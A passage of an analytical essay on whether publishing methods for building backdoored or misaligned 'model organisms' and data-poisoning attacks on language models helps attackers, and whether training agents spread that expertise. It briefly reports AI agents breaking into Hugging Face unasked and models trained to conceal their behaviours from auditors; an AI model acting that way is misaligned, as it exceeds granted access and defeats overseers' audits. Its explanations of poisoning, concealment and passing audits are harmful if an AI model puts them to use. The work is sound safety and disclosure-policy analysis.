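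A few defences involve implanting backdoors. *BackFlush* (2026) tests a model by adding another backdoor to it. In experiments at about a billion parameters, a model that already contained backdoors learned the new one with a lower initial error than a clean model did. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a backdoor in order to remove unknown ones, on the theory that different backdoors share internal mechanisms. Forethought had proposed a similar defence, in which the defender trains several passwords into a model, trains them out again, and hopes that the attacker's password disappears too. These methods require the ability to implant backdoors, although a fixed trigger with a harmless response should be enough.

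Organisms can also give false confidence. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that make their models easier to audit than models whose faults arose more diffusely. Hughes and colleagues consider backdoors made by cheap fine-tuning unrealistic. The language-switching model supports this concern, because its trigger entered during pretraining and an obvious kind of probe failed to detect its signal. Defenders would therefore learn the most from more organisms made by poisoning pretraining data, but so would outside attackers.

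## Whether publishing construction methods helps attackers more than defenders

An attacker who reads a paper on model organisms and then succeeds might have succeeded anyway. Uplift is the difference that the paper made:

*uplift = chance of success with the publication − chance of success without it*

Nobody can observe the same attacker's chance of success both with and without the published method, so any estimate of uplift depends on a guess about what the attacker already knew, could have worked out, or could have found elsewhere.

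A published construction method mainly improves the installation step of a data poisoning attack. Suppose, for illustration, that it doubles the chance of installing a hidden objective from 30 to 60 per cent, and that the objective has a one-half chance of surviving further training and a one-half chance of escaping detection. Someone posting text online, with a 10 per cent chance of getting it into the training data, would go from a 0.75 to a 1.5 per cent chance of success. An employee with an 80 per cent chance of access would go from 6 to 12 per cent, a gain eight times as large in percentage points. But an employee who trains models for a living and already knew the method would gain nothing from the paper.

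Defenders can also read a paper on implanting hidden objectives. If the paper makes every attacker a quarter more likely to implant one, it must also help defenders make implanted objectives a fifth less likely to escape detection, or attacks will succeed more often. Publication may also persuade more people to attempt attacks, which could matter more than any improvement in attackers' skill.

### Weighing what each side gains

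In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the largest versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether those arguments fit AI.

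Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, so a paper that harms security could still be worth publishing. On the attackers' side, they first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from one another, which they call counterfactual possession. They then consider whether attackers could apply the knowledge, which depends on whether attackers read research, what else they would need, and whether they could use knowledge meant for defence in attacks.

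Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". For construction methods, engineers at AI companies and the intelligence services of large states are probably above this zone, and someone who fills a website with text and hopes it works is probably below it. The zone might include an employee of a data supplier, a smaller state's intelligence service, or a hobbyist who can fine-tune a small model at home.

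Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Under the framework, the benefit to defenders also depends on how many people would start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how much it would cost to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, mainly because misuse of AI often exploits social habits that are hard to change. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, and people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices.

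Data poisoning fits this reasoning less well, because it exploits a company's training process, which the company can change. Only a few companies train the leading models, so few would need to adopt a good defence. But nobody has a complete defence. Models are vulnerable because they learn from whatever text they are given, and no developer can remove this weakness without giving up the method that makes the models useful.

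### What attackers could already read

Those who argue that organism research gives attackers little help first point out that the idea of implanting hidden behaviour is old. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a neural network, or who downloads a trained one and adapts it. A malicious trainer can change the training in any way, as long as the network still passes the customer's accuracy tests. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to recognise American road signs, but to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign carried a special sticker. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1 per cent. When they retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25 per cent on average.

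Anyone could therefore read in 2017 about a fault that ordinary tests miss and that survives some later training. Gu and colleagues said they wanted to encourage better tools for inspecting networks, which is the same justification many model organism researchers give now. The idea of corrupting training data was even older, and they cite attacks on spam filters and intrusion detection systems, along with a 2011 survey of such attacks.

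Researchers had also applied these ideas to language models before the 250-document study. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work that planted backdoors during pretraining, fine-tuning, and training on human feedback. An attacker who wants a model to give a fixed response to a fixed cue would gain little from another paper showing that this is possible.

This argument is strong for knowledge that is already public, since no decision today can undo its publication, but it is a weaker justification for publishing new work. Researchers sometimes argue that a paper adds little to what is already known, or that another group would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set these considerations aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

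In their poisoning research, Souly and colleagues used a gibberish attack that Zhang and colleagues had already published, so they revealed little new about how to make it. Hu and colleagues could then cite both teams when they built an agent that runs an attacker's command. Each paper may have given attackers little beyond the previous one, but an attacker who has all three knows considerably more than one who has only *BadNets*.

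### What organism research adds

In attack papers, the model usually learns a fixed response to a fixed cue, whereas researchers building model organisms have tried to implant goals. Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour one politician depending on the user's views, showing that fine-tuning could install behaviour more flexible than that. Knowing that this works would by itself help an attacker who was deciding whether to try.

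Researchers who build model organisms also work harder on concealment. The road-sign classifier in *BadNets* only had to pass an accuracy test, because it couldn't answer questions about its intentions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained many of their language models not to reveal their behaviours when asked. That is closer to what an attacker needs today, since developers question their models before release.

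Papers on model organisms also report how reliably a method works, on which models, and with how much data. An outside attacker cannot test a method on a model that another company has not yet trained, so published measurements may be the best substitute available, though the attempt to replicate *Sleeper Agents* showed that they are not a very good one.

These additions mostly help people who control fine-tuning, as the researchers did. Hu and colleagues' agentic backdoor is the best evidence that such research can also help someone who controls only pretraining data. It worked far better when they borrowed an idea from fine-tuning research.

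But the fine-tuning papers did not provide that uplift by themselves. Experienced researchers had to see that the idea might work in pretraining, adapt it, and train several models to test it. They published the result, so later readers do not have to repeat that work. Most of the uplift for a moderately skilled attacker probably came from the paper that applied the idea to pretraining. A review that considered each model organism paper separately could easily miss this.

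Researchers could replace some of this guesswork with an experiment that gives two equally skilled teams the same small model, the same limited access and the same harmless loyalty to install. One team would have the model organism papers, and the other only the older attack literature. The difference in their success would directly estimate the uplift, at least for people like them. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

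### A cleaner model organism

Research on emergent misalignment is a useful test case because one team set out to make better model organisms and then released everything. Betley and colleagues had found that training a model on insecure code could make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. But their best downloadable model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, gave misaligned answers only 6 per cent of the time and incoherent ones 33 per cent. A researcher studying its internals would have had trouble separating misalignment from general damage.

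Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, replaced the code with harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They asked each model eight open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment and coherence. The new 32-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 18 to 39 per cent of the time, depending on the training data, and incoherent answers less than 1 per cent of the time. The team summarises this as roughly 40 per cent misaligned and 99 per cent coherent.

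Turner and colleagues also made the fault easier to study. They produced it in nine models from three families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, although Google's Gemma models were less susceptible than the others. A Llama model with one billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 9 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of its answers were coherent. Changing a very small part of a larger model was enough to produce the fault. The researchers released all the code, datasets and trained models.

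This progress appears useful to attackers. Greater coherence removes an obvious warning sign, smaller model organisms let people with little money practise, and the released code spares them much of the trial and error.

But the new organisms are easier to catch in another way, because a model that gives alarming answers to more than a quarter of open-ended questions would fail an ordinary safety test. Of the three things organism research can add to attack papers, this work provides only measured reliability. Turner and colleagues did not try to conceal the misalignment, and the models have no complex goal, such as serving someone's interests. The work would be more useful to someone who wanted to damage a model than to someone who wanted to make it loyal to them.

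Readers also disputed how far the misalignment had spread. One argued that the new training data, in which people ask for advice and get bad advice, resembles the test questions much more closely than insecure code does. On this view, the experiment showed that misalignment spreads easily between subjects but only with difficulty from code to conversation. The researchers replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting a pyramid scheme is a considerable leap. If the reader is right, an attacker is less likely to produce a broad objective from a narrow set of examples.

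The benefit to other researchers is easier to see. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines medical, finance and sports organisms that appear to be the released ones. On 168 prompts outside the training subjects, with eight answers to each, they gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively. The rates therefore hold up on far more than the original eight questions. With such models already available, a new team can study what causes the misalignment without first spending weeks trying to reproduce it.

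Data made for safety research could also have ended up in a developer's pretraining corpus by accident, a risk unrelated to attackers. The datasets were at first available as plain text, and a reader warned that web crawlers might collect them. Another reader assumed that AI companies' crawlers also open ordinary compressed files, and recommended encrypting the data and putting the password in the instructions. The researchers thought harm was unlikely but archived the data. According to a later exchange, the archive has a public password, which keeps crawlers out but does not stop a person from opening it.

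### Why Anthropic published the 250-document study

Anthropic carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In a post about the results, it acknowledged that publishing them might encourage people to try such attacks, but judged that the benefits were greater. Later evidence is relevant to most of the reasons it gave.

Poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the trained model, so only the defender can adapt. This advantage depends on the developer having a full record of its training data, as it would under Forethought's Plan A.

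The order of moves favours the defender within a single training run, but that advantage is weaker and not guaranteed over several years. Companies train new models regularly, so an attacker who learns how last year's filter worked can write this year's text to get past it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a related problem with Grover, a model that researchers built to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. When the researchers removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

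Anthropic also argued that the result was less useful to attackers because their main problem is getting material into the training data, and the exact number of documents matters less. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page, it said, could make that page longer. The point about access is fair, but a longer page may not fully substitute for more pages, since Souly and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the total quantity of poison is not the only thing that matters.

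The study gave attackers little new skill, but it may have led more of them to think an attack was worth attempting. Someone who would reasonably give up on writing the 155,000 documents that the old percentage rule implied for the largest model might still write 250.

Some people tried to poison AI systems soon afterwards. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project launched that January that asked website owners to feed code containing errors to AI companies' crawlers. Its members were reportedly employees of major American AI companies. *'Otrovat ćemo vam modele'*, a Croatian news article from 24sata, reports the project's claim that a relatively small amount of bad data can spoil a model, and mentions Anthropic's study as background. The article makes this connection itself, so it is not evidence that the study inspired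 anyone.

If the project's members were encouraged by the 250-document result, they misread it. They want to make models worse in general, and the fixed number does not apply to that kind of damage. The result could therefore have persuaded people to try poisoning models without helping them succeed, which would be a nuisance to developers but would hardly count as uplift.

Anthropic's next reason was that attackers also have to make their poison withstand later training and targeted defences. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because Hu and colleagues' backdoor has since survived a full course of clean later training, though only in small models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), reports that Anthropic researchers co-wrote the study, so the company helped weaken its own argument. Later training remains an obstacle for more complex behaviours, which nobody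 has tested in the same way.

Finally, Anthropic wanted to alert defenders to an attack they might have thought impossible, and to the need for filters that can find a small, fixed number of documents in a huge training corpus. The warning spread well beyond AI developers. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, tells businesses that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. But a business that pays to use a chatbot cannot inspect the data its maker trained it on. So few companies can inspect that data that Anthropic could have contacted them privately.

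A private warning would still have been a poor substitute for publication. It would have missed developers that Anthropic didn't know about or didn't trust, and academic researchers could not have checked the claim or worked on filters. Souly and colleagues' central result also corrected a mistake that made defenders complacent, because companies with larger corpora had reason to think they were safer. On balance, Anthropic was probably right to publish the study. That conclusion depends on how simple the planted behaviour was, and it might not hold for a paper that showed how to install a lasting loyalty with a few hundred documents.

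### What researchers can hold back

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a team can separately release its insights, detailed results, code, data, trained models and easy-to-use tools, and that each helps different people. Expert attackers can usually rebuild code from a description, so releasing code helps less skilled attackers most. Trained models matter most to people who cannot afford to train their own. These distinctions also apply to model organisms, with some differences.

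| What researchers could withhold | Attackers who would miss it most | What defenders would lose |
|---|---|---|
| The finding that a fault is possible | People deciding whether to try | A warning and a reason to spend money on defences |
| Training data | Data suppliers and people who post text, who could reuse it | Realistic examples for testing filters |
| Code and settings | People who control fine-tuning but have little experience | An easy way to check and extend the result |
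| The organism's weights | People who want to practise against audits | Targets for testing auditing tools |
| Details of a company's filters and audits | Anyone whose material or model has to get past them | Outside criticism, and methods that other companies could copy |

For poisoning, releasing a model organism's training data may be a greater concern than releasing its weights, though arguments about open models usually focus on weights. An attacker can put text into another company's corpus but usually can't put weights into its products. A released organism would also have the researchers' objective rather than the attacker's. Bowen and colleagues have shown that data made for an organism can be reused as poison. The weights are still risky if an organism would directly help its users do harm, as a model that encourages political violence might.

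In their paper, Lamerton and Roger withhold relatively little of the construction method. They replace the politician's name with a letter and remove the harmful wording from their sample conversations, but they describe their training set-up in detail. The redactions prevent readers from getting advice on violence and avoid linking a real politician to the experiment. However, the redactions do little to hinder an attacker, who would have a different principal in mind. Lamerton and Roger also invite others to examine the models with white-box techniques, which would require giving those researchers access to the models.

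The paper also reproduces the audit prompts, including the instructions for the AI judges. A reader could use them to prepare a model to pass the same audit. But the prompts that did not name the politician never exposed the loyalty, so hiding those prompts would have protected a method that already failed. Publishing the prompts lets other researchers improve on what the auditors tried.

A company's current filters and audits are a different matter, because someone may be trying to get past them. Forethought suggests that companies could restrict information about their data filters and auditing techniques if experiments show that attackers gain a large advantage from practising against them. An experiment could compare how well the same team of mock attackers does with and without the details. If the details didn't help, there would be little reason for secrecy. If they helped a lot, the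 company could publish the general design and its error rates while keeping the working version private.

A company with weak audits would also prefer to keep them secret, and when audits are secret, outsiders have to take the company's word that a model has no hidden objectives. Shevlane and Dafoe note that openness currently gives people some view of what laboratories are doing and helps hold them accountable. An independent auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could preserve part of this, though auditors who depend on the company for access may be reluctant to criticise it.

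Outside researchers are also worse off when laboratories don't release their model organisms. The team that replicated *Sleeper Agents* had to build its own models and could not try pirate training on Anthropic's. The disagreement over how durable the backdoors were might have been much shorter if both teams had been able to test the same models. By contrast, outsiders could examine the earlier emergent misalignment models, identify their faults and make better ones.

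One compromise is to give material to researchers who ask for it. Grover's makers at first sent the larger models' weights to people who emailed them, then released the weights publicly several months later. Researchers who build a model organism could likewise share its training data on request and publish the paper and its results openly. But requests take effort to check, and an attacker with a university address might pass. Withholding the code and data will also delay attackers less if AI agents can rebuild a method from its description.

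Conference rules offer some guidance but leave most decisions to researchers. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a paper on cyber defence, reproduces a submission checklist that asks whether the authors have put safeguards in place before releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The checklist suggests usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters, but acknowledges that effective safeguards are hard to provide and asks only for a best-faith effort. The question concerns what a team releases with a paper, so it may not cover a written description of a dangerous method.

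### Software flaws and bird flu

In computer security, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and publish once the maker has had time to fix it. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, works because flaws are often easy to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe note that programmers can often write a fix within weeks, that the fix removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates deliver it to users. An attacker might also have found the flaw independently, so keeping quiet would offer little protection.

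Part of data poisoning fits this pattern well. The lapsed web domains that Carlini and colleagues reported were a flaw in the access step, which the dataset maintainers could fix. A construction method doesn't exploit a single mistake like this, so a researcher who discovers a more reliable way to install a hidden objective has no maker to notify and no patch to wait for. A model that someone has already downloaded may also never be repaired.

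In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. Landlords had no simple remedy short of replacing the locks, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe use the case to show that the norms of computer security can be a bad fit for problems that are expensive to fix. AI developers can respond more easily than landlords because they replace their models regularly and can improve their data checks each time.

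The dispute over H5N1 bird flu was more directly about withholding methods. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made viruses derived from H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. A US biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In February 2012, experts meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. The board changed its position the next month after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared that year.

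One obstacle to the original plan was that nobody had a workable system for giving the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. Such a system would be easier to start for AI, because only a few companies could filter a large pretraining corpus and they already exchange some safety information, whereas bird flu surveillance involves laboratories in many countries.

The comparison fails because the two kinds of research differ in the scale of possible harm and the difficulty of the work. A virus that escapes can spread on its own, while poisoned text affects only the models that train on it. Repeating the flu experiments required specialised laboratories and live virus, so leaving out the methods might have delayed an imitator for a long time. Many AI model organisms require only an open model, a dataset and some rented computing power. Withholding a simple fine-tuning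 recipe would therefore delay imitators less than withholding the flu methods.

Shevlane and Dafoe observe that publishing research on a pathogen does little for defenders if nobody can make a vaccine against it, and more if a treatment is likely to follow within a reasonable time. Data poisoning falls between these cases. Developers have no general way to remove a planted objective, but they can refuse to release a suspicious model, and studying models with deliberately implanted objectives helps them learn which signs to look for.

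If construction details were shared privately, someone would have to decide who receives them, and would tend to choose established laboratories. Turner and colleagues, who improved the emergent-misalignment organisms, worked with the support of a training programme for newcomers to AI safety, so they might not have had access to the originals under such a system.

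## Whether automating construction spreads the expertise

Withholding the details of a construction method delays attackers only if they need another person to supply them. An AI agent might work out the details from a short description, or someone might release a program that already contains them. Whether this would spread the expertise depends on what the expertise consists of. Someone who has read a good paper on a model organism knows roughly what the researchers did, but may still lack the practical skill that written instructions do not convey, which sociologists call tacit knowledge. The reader also has to do the work and check whether the result behaves as intended.

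### Why nobody could build a laser from the articles

In the best-known study of tacit knowledge, *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970 after keeping it secret for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could make another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later people at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

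Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned one, or taken on someone who had worked there. Laboratories left some gaps in the literature deliberately because they were competing. A member of the Canadian team told him that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

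But the experts also did not know which details mattered. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and led them to believe that the electrodes had to be made very precisely. One group found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly into shape, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins described a mistake made by people who worked from a circuit diagram. They put a heavy component on the bench, as anyone would, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the component close to the electrode.

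Collins did not rule out that written instructions could be enough. He mentions an unusually detailed article with scale drawings and part numbers, though one American laboratory that used it began by telephoning its authors. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) reports that Western scientists, partly because they lacked the tacit knowledge, had only just repeated measurements of sapphire that Russian scientists made twenty years earlier. An editorial in *Nature* quotes analysts who think a lack of tacit knowledge may be "an important limiting factor" for unskilled people who want to misuse published science.

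Building a model organism also takes tacit knowledge, such as which settings matter and what a failing training run looks like. The team that replicated *Sleeper Agents* used different models and found much more fragile backdoors. Similarly, a British group built what it thought was an exact copy of a working laser and could not get it to work. But a program is easier to copy than a laser, because released code contains every setting the researchers used, including those whose importance they never noticed.

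A pipeline that builds model organisms automatically would go further, because the user would name a behaviour and the program would write the data, train the model and test the result. Most of the tacit knowledge would be in the program, so the user could build a model organism without understanding how. That would be enough until the program failed on an unfamiliar model, and then the user would not know why.

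### Pipelines that build faulty models

*AuditBench* is the closest published work to such a pipeline. Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of a model for each of 14 behaviours. Language models wrote the training material, tried to get the finished models to confess, and graded the results. To check whether a behaviour had taken hold, the pipeline generated 50 scenarios meant to bring it out and scored the answers from 0 to 10. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the unmodified model. Another test measured how often each model admitted to its behaviour.

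The pipeline therefore does most of the labour and some of the checking, and it provides settings that work. People still did the design work, which included choosing the behaviours, noticing that the first models revealed them too easily, and deciding what to do about it. They also had full control of the models, which an attacker usually would not.

An independent test suggests that even the checking is less reliable than it looks. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) needed models with known faults to try out the new auditing method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Using criteria fixed in advance, they screened 13 of the smaller models released with *AuditBench*, which are based on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Only seven clearly showed their stated behaviour when compared with the ordinary Qwen.

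The other six may have the behaviour in a weaker form, and the two teams used different tests. But someone who downloaded one of the 13 and trusted its label would have had only about an even chance of getting a model that clearly showed the fault. The builders' main results are for a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the pipeline may work less well on Qwen. An attacker who used the pipeline on an untested model would face the same uncertainty.

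Automation has also reached cruder faults, since *AutoBackdoor* (2025) describes an AI agent that prepares backdoor attacks largely by itself.

### What general-purpose agents can do

Most agents that can train models were not built to plant faults. *PostTrainBench* (2026) measures how well they do ordinary training. An agent gets a small model that has only been pretrained and has ten hours on one graphics processor to raise the model's score on a particular test, choosing the data and training method itself. The benchmark uses four small models and seven tests, on subjects such as mathematics, programming and health. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2 per cent across the tests, compared with 51.1 per cent for the versions that the models' own developers had trained.

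Agents improved quickly after that. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports later scores on the same benchmark:

| Who did the training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (the model fresh from pretraining) | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 31.7% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 in the *TrainExplorer* framework | 39.0% |
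| The model's own developer | 51.1% |

The results behind these averages vary widely by task. On a test of calling software functions, the models that GPT-5.6 Sol trained scored 94 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the developers' models. On competition mathematics they scored 7.5 per cent, compared with 29 per cent. Agents do best when the task is narrow and the score is clear. Teaching a model one fixed response fits that description, but giving it a goal to pursue in unfamiliar situations does not, because there is no agreed way to score it.

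The same experiments bear on whether publications help automated attackers as well as human ones. Agents in the *TrainExplorer* framework plan their work from a library of more than 300 research papers. When the developers removed the planning stage, the score on one small model fell from 37.8 to 32.5 per cent. Agents without the framework also tended to stick to the first approach they tried. The papers in the library concern ordinary training, so this is only indirect evidence about model organisms, but it suggests that an agent with the relevant literature would do better than one relying on what it already knows.

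Agents inside AI companies work on harder problems, with more help. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, someone had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

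The OpenAI researchers who stepped in could recognise when an agent had gone wrong. A beginner with the same agent could not, so OpenAI's success rates probably overstate what a beginner would achieve. The same publication also gives some evidence that agents may spread expertise. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help colleagues whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI treats this as anecdotal, but the sessions passed on expertise as the telephone calls between laser laboratories did, and agents seem to be taking over some of that role.

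### Agents that repair models

Reducing a fault in a model takes many of the same skills as planting one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that try to reduce known faults such as deception, sycophancy and obeying jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results, and could not imitate a stronger model's answers.

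For all ten faults, the best method also reduced the fault on a test that the agents never saw. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The comparison covered seven of the faults, and each person had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of them. The agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

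This comparison favors the agents. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150, so anyone can now afford far more attempts than a human researcher would make.

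In another 30 runs, the agents started from an idea written by one of the human researchers. They first had to implement it faithfully, filling in any missing details. These runs did about as well as runs where the agents chose their own direction. Agents can apparently turn a written idea into a working training program without talking to the person who had it, whereas laser builders needed that contact. But Chen and colleagues did not report how closely the agents' versions matched what the human researchers had in mind, and a training program is easier to test than a laser.

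Automated research may also leave a more complete record than human research. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method. Another model compared the paper with the code and rejected the paper if it left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Few human authors face such a strict check, and an attacker who obtained these records would have little left to work out.

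Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much more capable model, giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could supply training data but could not change the training method. After about 60 hours, its best attempt used around 2,400 examples and scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. A small amount of data chosen by an agent can therefore change a leading company's model considerably before most of its alignment training. However, the agent could see the audit score after every attempt, which a data supplier could not.

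None of this shows that agents could install a hidden objective. The agents' success depended on having a good way to measure the fault. When they worked towards a single benchmark, the result did not generalise, and Chen and colleagues warn that agents would have nothing to aim at if a fault had no benchmark. This is a greater problem for defenders than for attackers, because attackers can write a test for the behaviour they want, while a developer has no test for a hidden objective it has not noticed. Attackers face a similar difficulty with concealment, because they cannot measure how a model would fare in an audit they have never seen.

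### A caution from the biology laboratory

A tool that does well on tests may not help a beginner in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted synthetic biology procedures, either with AI models or without them. Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI help completed the core task, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people against five, so the trial found no sign of uplift but could easily have missed a modest one.

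Models at the time already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge. According to the trial, such tests may mislead partly because they leave out manual skill, and partly because beginners may not know how to get expert help from a model.

The result may not apply to model organisms, for two reasons. The trial used models from mid-2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. More importantly, the participants had to do the work by hand, whereas an agent can build a model organism on its own. The trial is a better guide to the parts of an attack that an agent cannot do for its user, such as getting a job with a data supplier or judging whether a strange result is a failure.

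### A worked example

Automation would mainly raise the chance of installing the intended behaviour, which is one of the four steps in a poisoning attack. As an invented example, suppose a beginner working from published papers has a 0.2 chance of installing it once their material is in the training data, and an automated pipeline raises this to 0.8. The table compares an insider who has a 0.5 chance of getting material into the training data with someone posting online who has a 0.01 chance.

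| | Access | Access × installation, without the pipeline | Access × installation, with the pipeline | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Person posting online | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

Both attackers become four times as likely to complete the first two steps, but the insider's probability rises by fifty times as many percentage points. The objective would still have to survive later training and escape detection, so the probabilities of overall success would all be lower.

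Automation would matter most for people like the insider in this example, who have access but little skill. They could include a junior employee of a data supplier, a system administrator, or an intruder with stolen credentials. A company may worry less about such people because they would not know what to do with their access. If a pipeline could do the technical part for them, the company would have to protect its data from everyone who can change it, whatever their skills.

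The pipeline may also change the number of attackers. Suppose that five people would post poisoned text without the pipeline and 500 would try with it. The expected number who complete the first two steps would rise from 0.01 to 4. Most of that increase comes from the hundredfold rise in attempts, since each person is only four times as likely to succeed.

This calculation assumes that access stays at 0.01, but it might change. If hundreds of people used the same tool, their text might look alike, and developers could run the tool themselves to learn what to filter out. Chen and colleagues' agents did tend to converge on familiar methods, and for sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals used the same basic approach. Developers could not rely on this similarity for long, though, because agents can work less predictably when their operators insist on it.

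### Whether a special pipeline matters

One objection is that general-purpose agents already spread the skill, so a pipeline for building model organisms would add little. The benchmark scores largely support this. The *TrainExplorer* framework improved GLM-5.2's score by 7.3 points, while replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 added 8.2 points and moving to GPT-5.6 Sol added another 9.0. By this measure, a specialised framework adds slightly less than one new model release, so an attacker without it could wait for a better general agent.

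The objection is weaker for testing the model. An agent that trains a model to do mathematics can check whether the score went up. A pipeline such as the one for *AuditBench* also tests whether a planted behaviour appears when it should and whether the model admits to it. A beginner with a general agent might not think of those tests, or might accept a bad one. If researchers withhold part of a pipeline, it may therefore be better to withhold the tests than the training code, although other researchers need the same tests to know whether their model organisms are any good.

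The other main objection is that attackers will still struggle to get material into someone else's training data. This is right for outsiders who post text online, and the table shows that a better pipeline helps them little. But the objection holds only if automation doesn't also improve access, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. If agents raised the outsider's access from 0.01 to 0.1, the outsider's figure in the table would rise from 0.008 to 0.08, a larger change than the pipeline made. Safety researchers who build model organisms have no reason to automate gaining access, so that danger comes from general cyber capability.

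A pipeline also would not let an outsider test the model that another company trains next. Six *AuditBench* models failed their screening, which suggests that success on one model is a poor guide to success on another.

### Safeguards

AI companies could train their models to refuse to build faulty models, but many harmless requests look much like harmful ones. A shop may want an assistant that recommends its own products, and a safety researcher may want one with a concealed preference in order to test an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote some of their training material with a version of Claude that lacked its usual refusals. Strict refusals would therefore obstruct defenders unless companies made exceptions for researchers they had vetted.

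Refusals are also a safeguard only for models that companies keep on their own servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, train away its refusals and run it without supervision. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The lag may be shorter in the ability to train models. In the *TrainExplorer* comparison, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored less than one point below Claude Opus 4.8 and about four below GPT-5.6 Sol.

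Even so, a capable agent would not run on an ordinary laptop. *AutoTrainess* (2026), which describes another framework for automated training, reports that a smaller open model with 35 billion parameters did poorly. An attacker would need one of the largest open-weight models and would probably have to rent the computers to run it. Rental companies could keep records and respond to reports of misuse, but they would have little reason to inspect an ordinary training job.

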